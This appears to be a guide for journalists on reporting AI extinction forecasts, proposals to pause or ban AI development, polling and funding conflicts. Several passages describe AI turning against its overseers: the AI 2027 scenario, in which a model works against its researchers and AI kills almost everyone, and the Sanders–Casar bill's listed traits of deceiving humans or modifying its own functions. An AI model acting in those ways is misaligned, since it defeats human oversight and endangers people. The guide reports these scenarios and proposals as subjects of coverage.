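Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a story instead of giving a percentage. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might use AI agents to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. Late in 2027, researchers find signs that the company's most advanced model is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

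The story has two endings, which share the same events up to the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee chooses to continue, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the model and the company builds successors that people can understand better. Humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* is therefore a conditional forecast that states what it assumes people will do. Those assumptions are easy to leave out, and a writer who retells only the race ending makes it seem inevitable.

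AI 2027 tries to discourage that reading. It presents its scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and invites people to dispute it and to debate more widely how to steer toward a good future. Its writers added the slowdown ending after finishing the race ending to show a more hopeful course from the same starting point, but they did not endorse everything that people do in it. Alexander's later essay confirms that he was not resigned to a race. He writes that the natural strategy was to work as hard as possible for a global pause while preparing a backup. He also recalls that the AI safety community considered a pause unlikely until about 2023, then raised its estimate as the public reacted to ChatGPT. That estimate changed too quickly to be a good basis for calling any outcome inevitable.

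Still, presenting the forecast as a story works against the authors' intentions. Each convincing detail makes a story feel more probable, although it makes that exact story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. That is not the chance of the disaster itself, since other routes could lead to it. The date in the title can also mislead readers. When the scenario was published, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the main events, but thought it more likely than not that these would come later. A reporter who treats the end of 2027 as a deadline has misunderstood the forecast, whether or not anything happens by then.

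Writers can cite *AI 2027* without fatalism. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) refers to it as one description of how humans could lose control. The essay says this outcome is "not guaranteed" but could be more likely than not, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Readers can see how the estimate and the ban are connected, even if they reject either one.

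### Wording a forecast

A good forecast states what might happen, by when, how likely it is, who thinks so and what they assume people will do. Few sentences can hold all of this, but a short article can. The condition is usually what writers leave out, and they can often restore it in a few words. These drafts and revisions are invented:

| Draft | What it treats as settled | Revision, if the reporting supports it |
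|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030." | That companies will keep building and nobody will stop them | "The company expects to build superintelligence by 2030 if it can raise the money and no law prevents it." |
| "AI will wipe out a third of the city's clerical jobs." | That employers will replace staff instead of retraining them | "A third of the city's clerical jobs would go if employers carry out the plans they described in the survey." |
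| "The AI race cannot be stopped." | That no agreement is possible | "Neither government has offered to stop first." |
| "Experts fear AI will escape human control." | That someone will build an AI able to escape | "Experts fear that AI will escape human control if companies build systems that can improve themselves." |

The revision about the two governments is less dramatic than the draft, but a reporter can check it, and it will become false as soon as either government makes an offer.

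*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, makes its frightening claim conditional. It says that human extinction is the expected outcome "if researchers build superintelligent AI" with anything like current methods, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same structure. In the terms of the formula, both works put P(harm if built) close to 100% and leave P(built) to their readers. Such writing would be fatalistic if it said that someone is sure to build superintelligent AI, though critics often call it fatalistic without that claim. A separate objection is that the estimate of the danger may be much too high.

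The condition can also disappear within a single document. *The Problem* says elsewhere that laboratories are "currently building tech that is likely to cause human extinction". This wording is more urgent, but it assumes the laboratories will succeed. The text also quotes two estimates by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and a risk of "more than 50%". The second has no date, so an editor should not print the two side by side as if Hinton's estimate had risen fivefold.

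Writers can also present the future as open without enough evidence. An essay in The Conversation (2026) advises journalists to stop presenting AI as inevitable and to emphasise human autonomy and choice. This is good advice where people do have a choice. But "we can still choose a different future" is a factual claim, and a writer who has not found anyone both able and willing to change course has no more evidence for it than Dally had for saying that nobody could. The essay also recommends turning from apocalyptic visions to present risks, but that is a separate issue, since a writer can describe a present harm as inevitable or a possible extinction as preventable.

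The word "we" can obscure who has the power to act. Irving's "our actions" could refer to AI executives, heads of government, voters or everyone alive, who have very different amounts of power. A reader told that "we" must act may feel responsible for something that only a few hundred people can decide. Whether such messages leave readers hopeless or willing to act is a question for audience research, but the inaccuracy is reason enough to be specific. If these are the decisions the forecaster has in mind, "The outcome depends on whether Congress passes a licensing law and whether China agrees to inspections" would tell readers whose decisions matter.

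Finally, a conditional forecast should be precise enough to check. "If the companies continue, disaster will follow" has no deadline, so years without a disaster could never prove it wrong. "If companies keep training larger models without new safeguards, one will cause a death by the end of 2028" is testable if the writer defines "safeguard". If a government then imposes safeguards and nobody dies, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, because the condition was never met. Anyone checking the forecast in 2029 therefore has to find out what the companies and governments did, as well as whether anyone died.

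## Reporting proposals to stop, slow or regulate AI

When a forecast depends on what Congress or a company does next, readers have a reason to ask what either of them should do. Campaigners, legislators and executives have proposed everything from a six-month halt to a permanent ban, and headline writers often shorten all of these proposals to "stop AI". A reporter can explain any of them without recommending it, but has to use exact terms and examine each one in the same way.

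### Describing a remedy without endorsing it

A pause is a temporary halt to development, and a ban is a lasting prohibition. A slowdown lowers the pace, while regulation sets rules under which development continues. Writers often swap the terms. For example, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause, which Fortune (2023) called a "6-month ban" in its headline.

Five questions bring out most of what readers need to know about a proposal:

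- What exactly would stop?
- Who would enforce it?
- How would they check that companies complied?
- What would allow development to start again?
- What is the main objection, and how do supporters answer it?

A reporter who writes "the bill will keep AI under human control" states the sponsors' promise as fact. The reporter can attribute it by writing "its sponsors say the bill would keep AI under human control." A reporter who calls a limit "common-sense" or "draconian" also takes a side.

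Continuing AI development as it is now is also a policy, and the same questions apply to it. An article that criticises a ban because nobody has explained how to verify compliance should also report how anyone verifies the companies' existing safeguards.

*Time* magazine published a news report and an essay about banning superintelligent AI within about two weeks of each other. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, then argued for a ban in an essay that *Time* labelled as opinion (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Readers can check whether the push is growing by counting bills and sponsors, but the claim that governments must ban superintelligent AI needs an argument.

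### The proposals compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised both the 2023 letter and a statement against superintelligence in October 2025. On September 23, 2026, the day *Time* published Miotti's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an example of ordinary regulation. The table's details of Miotti's proposal come from *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan he wrote with colleagues.

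| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | How they would check | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if the companies refused | Not specified, though the pause had to be "verifiable" | The end of a period of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support |
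| Miotti | Development of superintelligence | National regulators, backed by a treaty | Licences tied to computing power | Nothing for at least 20 years |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Monitoring of models from development onward | For the temporary part, a working department with safety rules |
| Altman and Brockman | Models beyond an agreed limit | Not specified | A score for predicting text | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
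| EU AI Act | Models that break the rules | The European Commission | Company documents, tests and incident reports | Compliance |

If supporters of a proposal don't say how it would work, that is worth reporting. They may not have worked out a method, or they may want agreement on the aim first. A reporter can ask which it is.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. Fortune reported that the signers also asked governments for liability rules, money for safety research and new regulators, so a writer who mentions only the pause leaves out much of the letter.

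Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, objected to the proposed pause because only governments could stop every team, and letting them halt technologies they did not understand would, he argued, set a terrible precedent. The Future of Life Institute partly answered this objection in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that the pause would affect a very small pool of companies and would not cover AI research in general or products already on sale. This addresses the concern about scale better than the concern about precedent.

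No leading developer paused after the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", and many companies have since trained models far more capable than GPT-4. The letter is now useful as history, but a reporter who presents its GPT-4 threshold as a current proposal would be describing a ban on many of the AI models people use every day.

### The superintelligence statement

According to the Future of Life Institute, those who signed the one-sentence 2025 statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

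Even the statement's signers describe it differently. One, in an Asia Times essay, contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Stuart Russell, who also signed, wrote that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it lasts until they are met. A reporter can avoid choosing between them by writing "a ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it".

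Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It didn't specify who would judge the consensus, or whether 70% of researchers would be enough. Supporters can answer that a public statement shows how many people share an aim, and that legislators draft the details later. The Sanders–Casar bill is a test of whether legislators can supply those details.

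### Miotti's prohibition and the bill in Congress

In his *Time* essay, Miotti urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that he thinks there have already been warnings, and a reporter should ask which incidents he means. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* makes the same demand, arguing that superintelligence could cause human extinction. People who want stronger evidence before acting object that a prohibition gives up large benefits because of a prediction. Miotti's side replies that with this technology, proof may come too late to be useful.

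The 2025 statement and the Sanders bill use "superintelligence" differently. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the term in the statement meant AI "vastly more capable than humans". Cappelletti's report on the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), defined it as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. But the sponsors' own summary sets a much lower threshold, because it also covers systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Reporters who use "superintelligence" for both proposals should explain that it covers different systems in each.

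The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives examples such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Companies would need the new department's approval before releasing an advanced system. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

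Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the strongest objection to the wording. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors' own press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. Casar said correctly that it would not pause all AI systems, but that does not answer the objection about the most capable ones. A better reply is that, according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A reporter could ask Casar whether a company may keep selling a model while it removes them, and whether anyone knows how to remove the ability to do AI research without damaging the ability to write code.

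Others object that China would continue while American companies stopped. Sanders told Cappelletti that the two countries would have to cooperate, and compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. The Cold War comparison is weaker on verification, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

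### Limits that move

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want companies to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). They also write that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. They are therefore proposing to slow development under certain conditions, and reporting this as "OpenAI calls for halt" would be wrong.

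Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist put forward eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Before each word of a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. (Models actually use fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) If p is the probability that it gave to the word that really came next, then

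loss = the average of −ln p over the text

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a perplexity that companies agree not to go below.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Perplexity does not measure reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

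In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with published weights, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). By that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

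Kaplan himself reports that Pachocki proposed basing limits on loss "and other measurements", which gives Pachocki's side an answer. The two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, made a more basic objection, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that people can raise may still restrain a company today, as a speed limit does, and OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until someone specifies a number, a reporter can describe this as a proposal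 to agree on limits but should not write that OpenAI has accepted one.

### Ordinary regulation

The AI Act requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Development continues unless the European Commission finds a problem. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

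People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction object that such rules let companies keep building it and rely heavily on documents those companies write. Supporters of regulation answer that officials can also run their own tests, and that existing institutions can enforce these rules now, while a global ban would need new ones. Which side is right depends mostly on whether tests can detect the danger in time. Companies complain, by contrast, that compliance is expensive and drives work to places with fewer rules.

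Some groups worried about superintelligence prefer measures short of a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". A reporter who divided everyone into supporters of a ban and people unconcerned about the danger would leave out positions like his.

### From deviance to controversy

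In 2023, the press treated a pause and a full shutdown differently. Reporters covered the open letter calling for a six-month pause as a dispute between experts, though many doubted that anyone would comply. A week after its release, *Time* published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that six months was too little and that governments should shut down all large training runs. The next day, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed. The shutdown proposal was close to Hallin's sphere of deviance, where views get no serious hearing, even though a major magazine had printed the case for it.

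The 2025 statement attracted far more coverage. The Future of Life Institute listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* among the outlets that reported it. The organisers had an interest in making that list long, and it does not show how seriously the outlets treated the proposal. Bloomberg's headline, for example, began with Prince Harry, and a report that focuses on a ban's famous supporters can leave the ban itself unexamined.

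By September 2026, reporters were covering prohibition as they would any other contested bill. Cappelletti, writing for the Associated Press, described the bill's penalties, its "long odds" in Congress, the employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed it, and the argument about China and Sanders's reply to it. Roll Call examined what the new department would do. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill by analysing its definitions, which suggests that it took the proposal seriously.

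Hallin's theory would predict this change, because political and business leaders had begun to disagree in public. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, while Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who published an essay on the subject that month, supported it. Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Three years earlier, slowing down had been the radical demand. Sanders now called the executives' position "a start, but it's not enough", according to Tangermann (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years*.

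These examples show which way press coverage has moved, but not how far the press as a whole has moved. Measuring that would require counting articles across many outlets, including those that ignored the bill. Some proposals have also gained more acceptance than others. Heads of leading companies support a slowdown, and a ban on superintelligence has sponsors in Congress. Halting all AI remains close to the sphere of deviance, and Casar was careful to say he was not proposing it.

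### What polls on pace, pauses and bans measure

The best-known recent figure comes from a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, presented in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The survey found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Associated Press report by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The question did not separate people who wanted AI development slowed, made safer or stopped, so the 64% figure does not show how many would support a ban.

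Pollsters have sometimes asked about remedies directly. After the 2023 letter, the polling firm YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities, in *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (2023), estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Those polls are old, but the gap between them is a reason for caution about polls on a policy that most people have only just heard of.

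The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its 2025 statement. A commenter on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes the poll's main results. Only 5% of Americans supported fast, unregulated development, while 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The AP-NORC figure is also 64%, but this is a coincidence. The institute's figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe with people who would never accept it, so it would be false to say that 64% want a permanent ban.

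CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on a September 2026 poll under a headline saying that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

| Claim in a draft | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not |
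|---|---|---|
| "Most Americans want AI to slow down" | CBS News | Quinnipiac on human survival |
| "Most Americans want AI companies to meet safety standards" | Quinnipiac on standards | AP-NORC on pace |
| "Most Americans oppose superhuman AI unless it is proven safe" | The institute's 2025 poll | AP-NORC on pace |
| "Most Americans want to ban AI" | None of these polls | All of them |

The polls are compatible, because a person can fear extinction, want AI to slow down, favour safety standards and still oppose a halt. Few of the polls' questions include the drawbacks of a halt or how long it would last. Support could fall once people hear the objections, or rise once they hear the replies.

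### False balance and the climate comparison

Supporters of a halt sometimes say that reporters who quote their opponents repeat the false balance of earlier climate journalism. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, is the classic evidence of that false balance. They randomly sampled 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In coverage of what causes warming, about 53% of articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural variation explains it. About 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6% presented only the human contribution.

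The Boykoffs could call this bias because they could compare the coverage with the research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reviewed that research and reported a human influence on the climate. Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), examined the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that rejected that conclusion. Reporters were therefore giving about half of the attention to a position that hardly appeared in the research. But the consensus had grown during the years the Boykoffs studied. The panel was much more cautious in 1990 than in 1995, so an evenly balanced article was more defensible at the start of the period than at the end.

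AI researchers disagree about the size of the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

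Capabilities have advanced greatly since then, and some of those researchers have probably changed their minds. A newer survey might find more agreement, but it would still collect forecasts about systems nobody has built, whereas climate scientists could compare their theories with temperature records. On the evidence of the earlier survey, therefore, an article that gives similar space to supporters and opponents of a slowdown is not false balance.

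The comparison fails in a second way when the subject is a ban, because even complete agreement that a danger is real would not settle what to do about it. The Boykoffs also found that about 78% of the coverage they studied of action on climate balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, which they treated as a departure from what scientists were calling for. But scientists who agree about the cause of warming can disagree about carbon taxes, nuclear power and how much the present generation should pay, and their expertise in physics does not make them authorities on all of these.

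AI coverage can still create false balance, mostly on narrower points that evidence can settle. For example, it would be misleading to write that "critics say" the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems that match human performance, because its sponsors' summary includes those words. The opposite error, false consensus, is just as easy to make. "Scientists agree that AI could kill everyone" hides the difference between a researcher who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50%, and "experts dismiss extinction fears" leaves out the large minority who put the risk at 10% or more.

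## Choosing sources and declaring interests

A reporter's choice of sources affects whether an article exaggerates agreement or disagreement among experts, who gets the blame, and which remedies readers hear about. At the invented hospital, the vendor's spokesperson would probably blame the hospital's settings for the lost files and recommend staff training. The hospital's executives would blame the missing confirmation step and demand that the vendor restore it. The database manager would describe the warning that the executives ignored, and a campaigner would blame competition among AI companies and call for a halt. All four could be telling the truth. But a reporter who calls only the vendor and the executives will write about a contract dispute, and readers won't learn about the warning or the proposed halt.

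### Who gets quoted

In 2018, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford studied British coverage of AI in *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles took their subject from an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as universities did. The figures are dated, since they come from four years before ChatGPT, but they show how convenient company announcements are for busy reporters, who can get a subject, a date and somebody to quote from one.

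In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined whether coverage of AI products differed when the people quoted had a stake in them. They collected 208 articles about AI published between July 2021 and June 2022: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it gave more prominence to AI's benefits or to its costs, such as risks and technical failures. The coders' agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People counted as "invested" if they worked on the AI product under discussion, so the group includes university researchers describing their own systems.

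| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but they don't prove that the sources changed the tone. A reporter covering a product launch has a reason to call the company, and the news may be good regardless of whom the reporter quotes. The sample also includes opinion essays, which can be negative without quoting anyone. One is by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, critics of the industry whom Google had dismissed.

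Reporters can also add criticism themselves. Vicsek and colleagues found that costs still predominated in about a fifth of the articles that quoted only invested people, with the journalists voicing their own objections. This happened in 38% of such articles in *The New York Times* but only 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

The study measured the tone of articles and did not record whom they blamed or what they proposed. Of the 208 articles, 155 quoted somebody from a company and eight quoted an activist. Few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass unemployment. Readers would therefore rarely have come across anyone who wanted AI development to stop. That has changed since legislators began to propose bans, and a reporter can repeat the count on recent articles in an afternoon.

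### Who pays for the reporting

Donors can influence coverage before a reporter contacts any sources. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, trains journalists for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, *MIT Technology Review* and *Time*, according to the center's *Fellowship*. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of that. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1%. All three also fund work on the dangers of AI.

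In October 2026 the Tarbell Center pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. Its first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton will make for the American public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

Such funding led to a dispute at NBC News. In autumn 2025 NBC reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that Tarbell was paying the reporter, and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Tani writes that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself.

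Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a strict firewall separates the centre's funding from what its fellows write. "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles," he said, and he accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, including some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but suggests that editors be cautious about taking journalists paid by a group with a point of view. He also discloses that his own outlet, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

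The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a broader complaint, based on a review of articles by the 2025 fellows that found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent subjects. But it does not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may write about the same things. Its examples also include deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which are not concerns specific to people who fear extinction.

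The article's evidence about staffing is more persuasive. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. When a newsroom shrinks, reporters covering a subject that attracts outside money can keep their jobs while reporters on other subjects lose theirs. A firewall can stop a donor from ordering or vetting a story, but it cannot prevent this effect, which can happen even if everyone is honest.

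AI companies also give newsrooms money. OpenAI is adding $10 million, half of it in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The programme helps newsrooms use AI and does not pay for reporting about it, but an editor whose newsroom depends on those credits still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

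### Licences and lawsuits

Most large publishers have a more direct interest, because AI companies pay them for their articles or have taken the articles without paying. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University counted 146 deals and 23 lawsuits between news publishers and AI companies in three years, according to the Reuters Institute's *A. G. Sulzberger on why publishers should fight AI companies (and how)*. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that News Corp's deal with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years and that its deal with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year.

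Several outlets have interests on more than one side. The table combines Press Gazette's lists, which run to May 2026, with the newsrooms that have hosted Tarbell fellows, according to Tani and the Washington Examiner.

| Outlet | AI companies it or its owner has deals with | AI companies it or its owner is suing | Tarbell fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity | None listed |
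| *The Wall Street Journal* (News Corp) | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity | None listed |
| *The Guardian* | OpenAI, Google, ProRata | Cohere | Yes |
| The Verge (Vox Media) | OpenAI | Cohere | Yes |
| *Time* | OpenAI, Perplexity, ProRata | None listed | Yes |
| Axios | OpenAI | None listed | None listed |

Axios's deal with OpenAI matters to the dispute over Anthropic and human free will because the Axios report quoted OpenAI's chief executive in favour of keeping humans in charge. No published evidence shows that the deal influenced the article, but readers deciding how far to trust a story about one AI company would want to know that the publisher does business with that company's main rival.

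A publisher that sues AI companies may favour similar remedies to one that licenses work to them. The licensor needs its customer to keep paying, and a publisher that wins damages needs the defendant to be able to pay them. Both have a financial reason to prefer copyright payments to a halt in AI development. Publishers that are losing readers to AI summaries might gain from a halt, but few of them have asked for one.

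Licensing deals with AI companies have also disappointed some publishers. Links in AI products at first brought noticeably more readers to publishers with deals than to those without, but that advantage had almost vanished by the end of 2025 (Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*). A disappointed publisher may write more freely about the AI company that licenses its work, or may keep quiet in the hope of better terms.

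*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and by early November 2026 a judge had not yet ruled on the main question, whether training AI on news articles is "fair use" under copyright law. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers in the case claim rights to 10.8 million works and want damages for each. If every work qualified for the usual statutory minimum of $750, the total would be $8.1 billion.

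In its response, OpenAI chose sources that supported its side. On October 30 it published extracts from 20 supportive court filings and accused the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". The filers included librarians, law professors, an investment firm and the United States government. Rijo points out that the post mentioned no filing on the publishers' side. It also left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks the training was probably fair but ChatGPT's copying of web pages into its answers probably is not.

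### Sulzberger's call to fight

On June 1, 2026, A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, told a congress of news executives in Marseille that AI companies had committed "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He named Google, Meta and OpenAI, said his company had spent $20 million on lawsuits, and urged other publishers to join the fight (Hertsgaard, 2026, *Why Aren’t Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?*). He also wanted publishers to press legislators for strong copyright protection, limits on programs that copy websites, and a requirement that AI companies disclose how they use journalism (GXpress, *Power without responsibility*).

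Sulzberger did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. He said that there was "nothing inherently bad" about the technology and that the companies' actions needed reform, according to Evelegh, in *AI, Journalism and the Uncertain Future of the Public Square*. His speech harshly criticized named companies but proposed a remedy that would let them continue if they paid.

The *Times* newsroom did not report the speech, although the company's business side issued the text as a press release. Hertsgaard attributes the silence there and elsewhere to journalists' old habit of not covering themselves or their competitors. The habit prevents self-promotion, but it also leaves readers unaware of a campaign that bears on the paper's AI coverage. The paper's articles about OpenAI commonly mention the lawsuit. When they concern new AI laws, they could also mention that the publisher is lobbying for some.

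Defenders of the *Times* would say that its reporters work independently of its publisher's lawsuits. Tarbell says the same about its donors, and an editor who accepts this from one but not the other should have a reason. One relevant difference is that Tarbell's donors pay for reporters to cover a particular subject, whereas the lawsuit does not determine how many people the *Times* assigns to AI.

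### Weiss-Blatt's criticism and *The AI Doc*

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, thinks reporters examine companies' interests much more closely than those of people who warn about extinction. In her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that coverage rarely mentions two overlapping movements behind the warnings. These are the rationality movement, which grew around the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, whose supporters try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. She traces the funding of hundreds of organisations to three donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who later went to prison for fraud.

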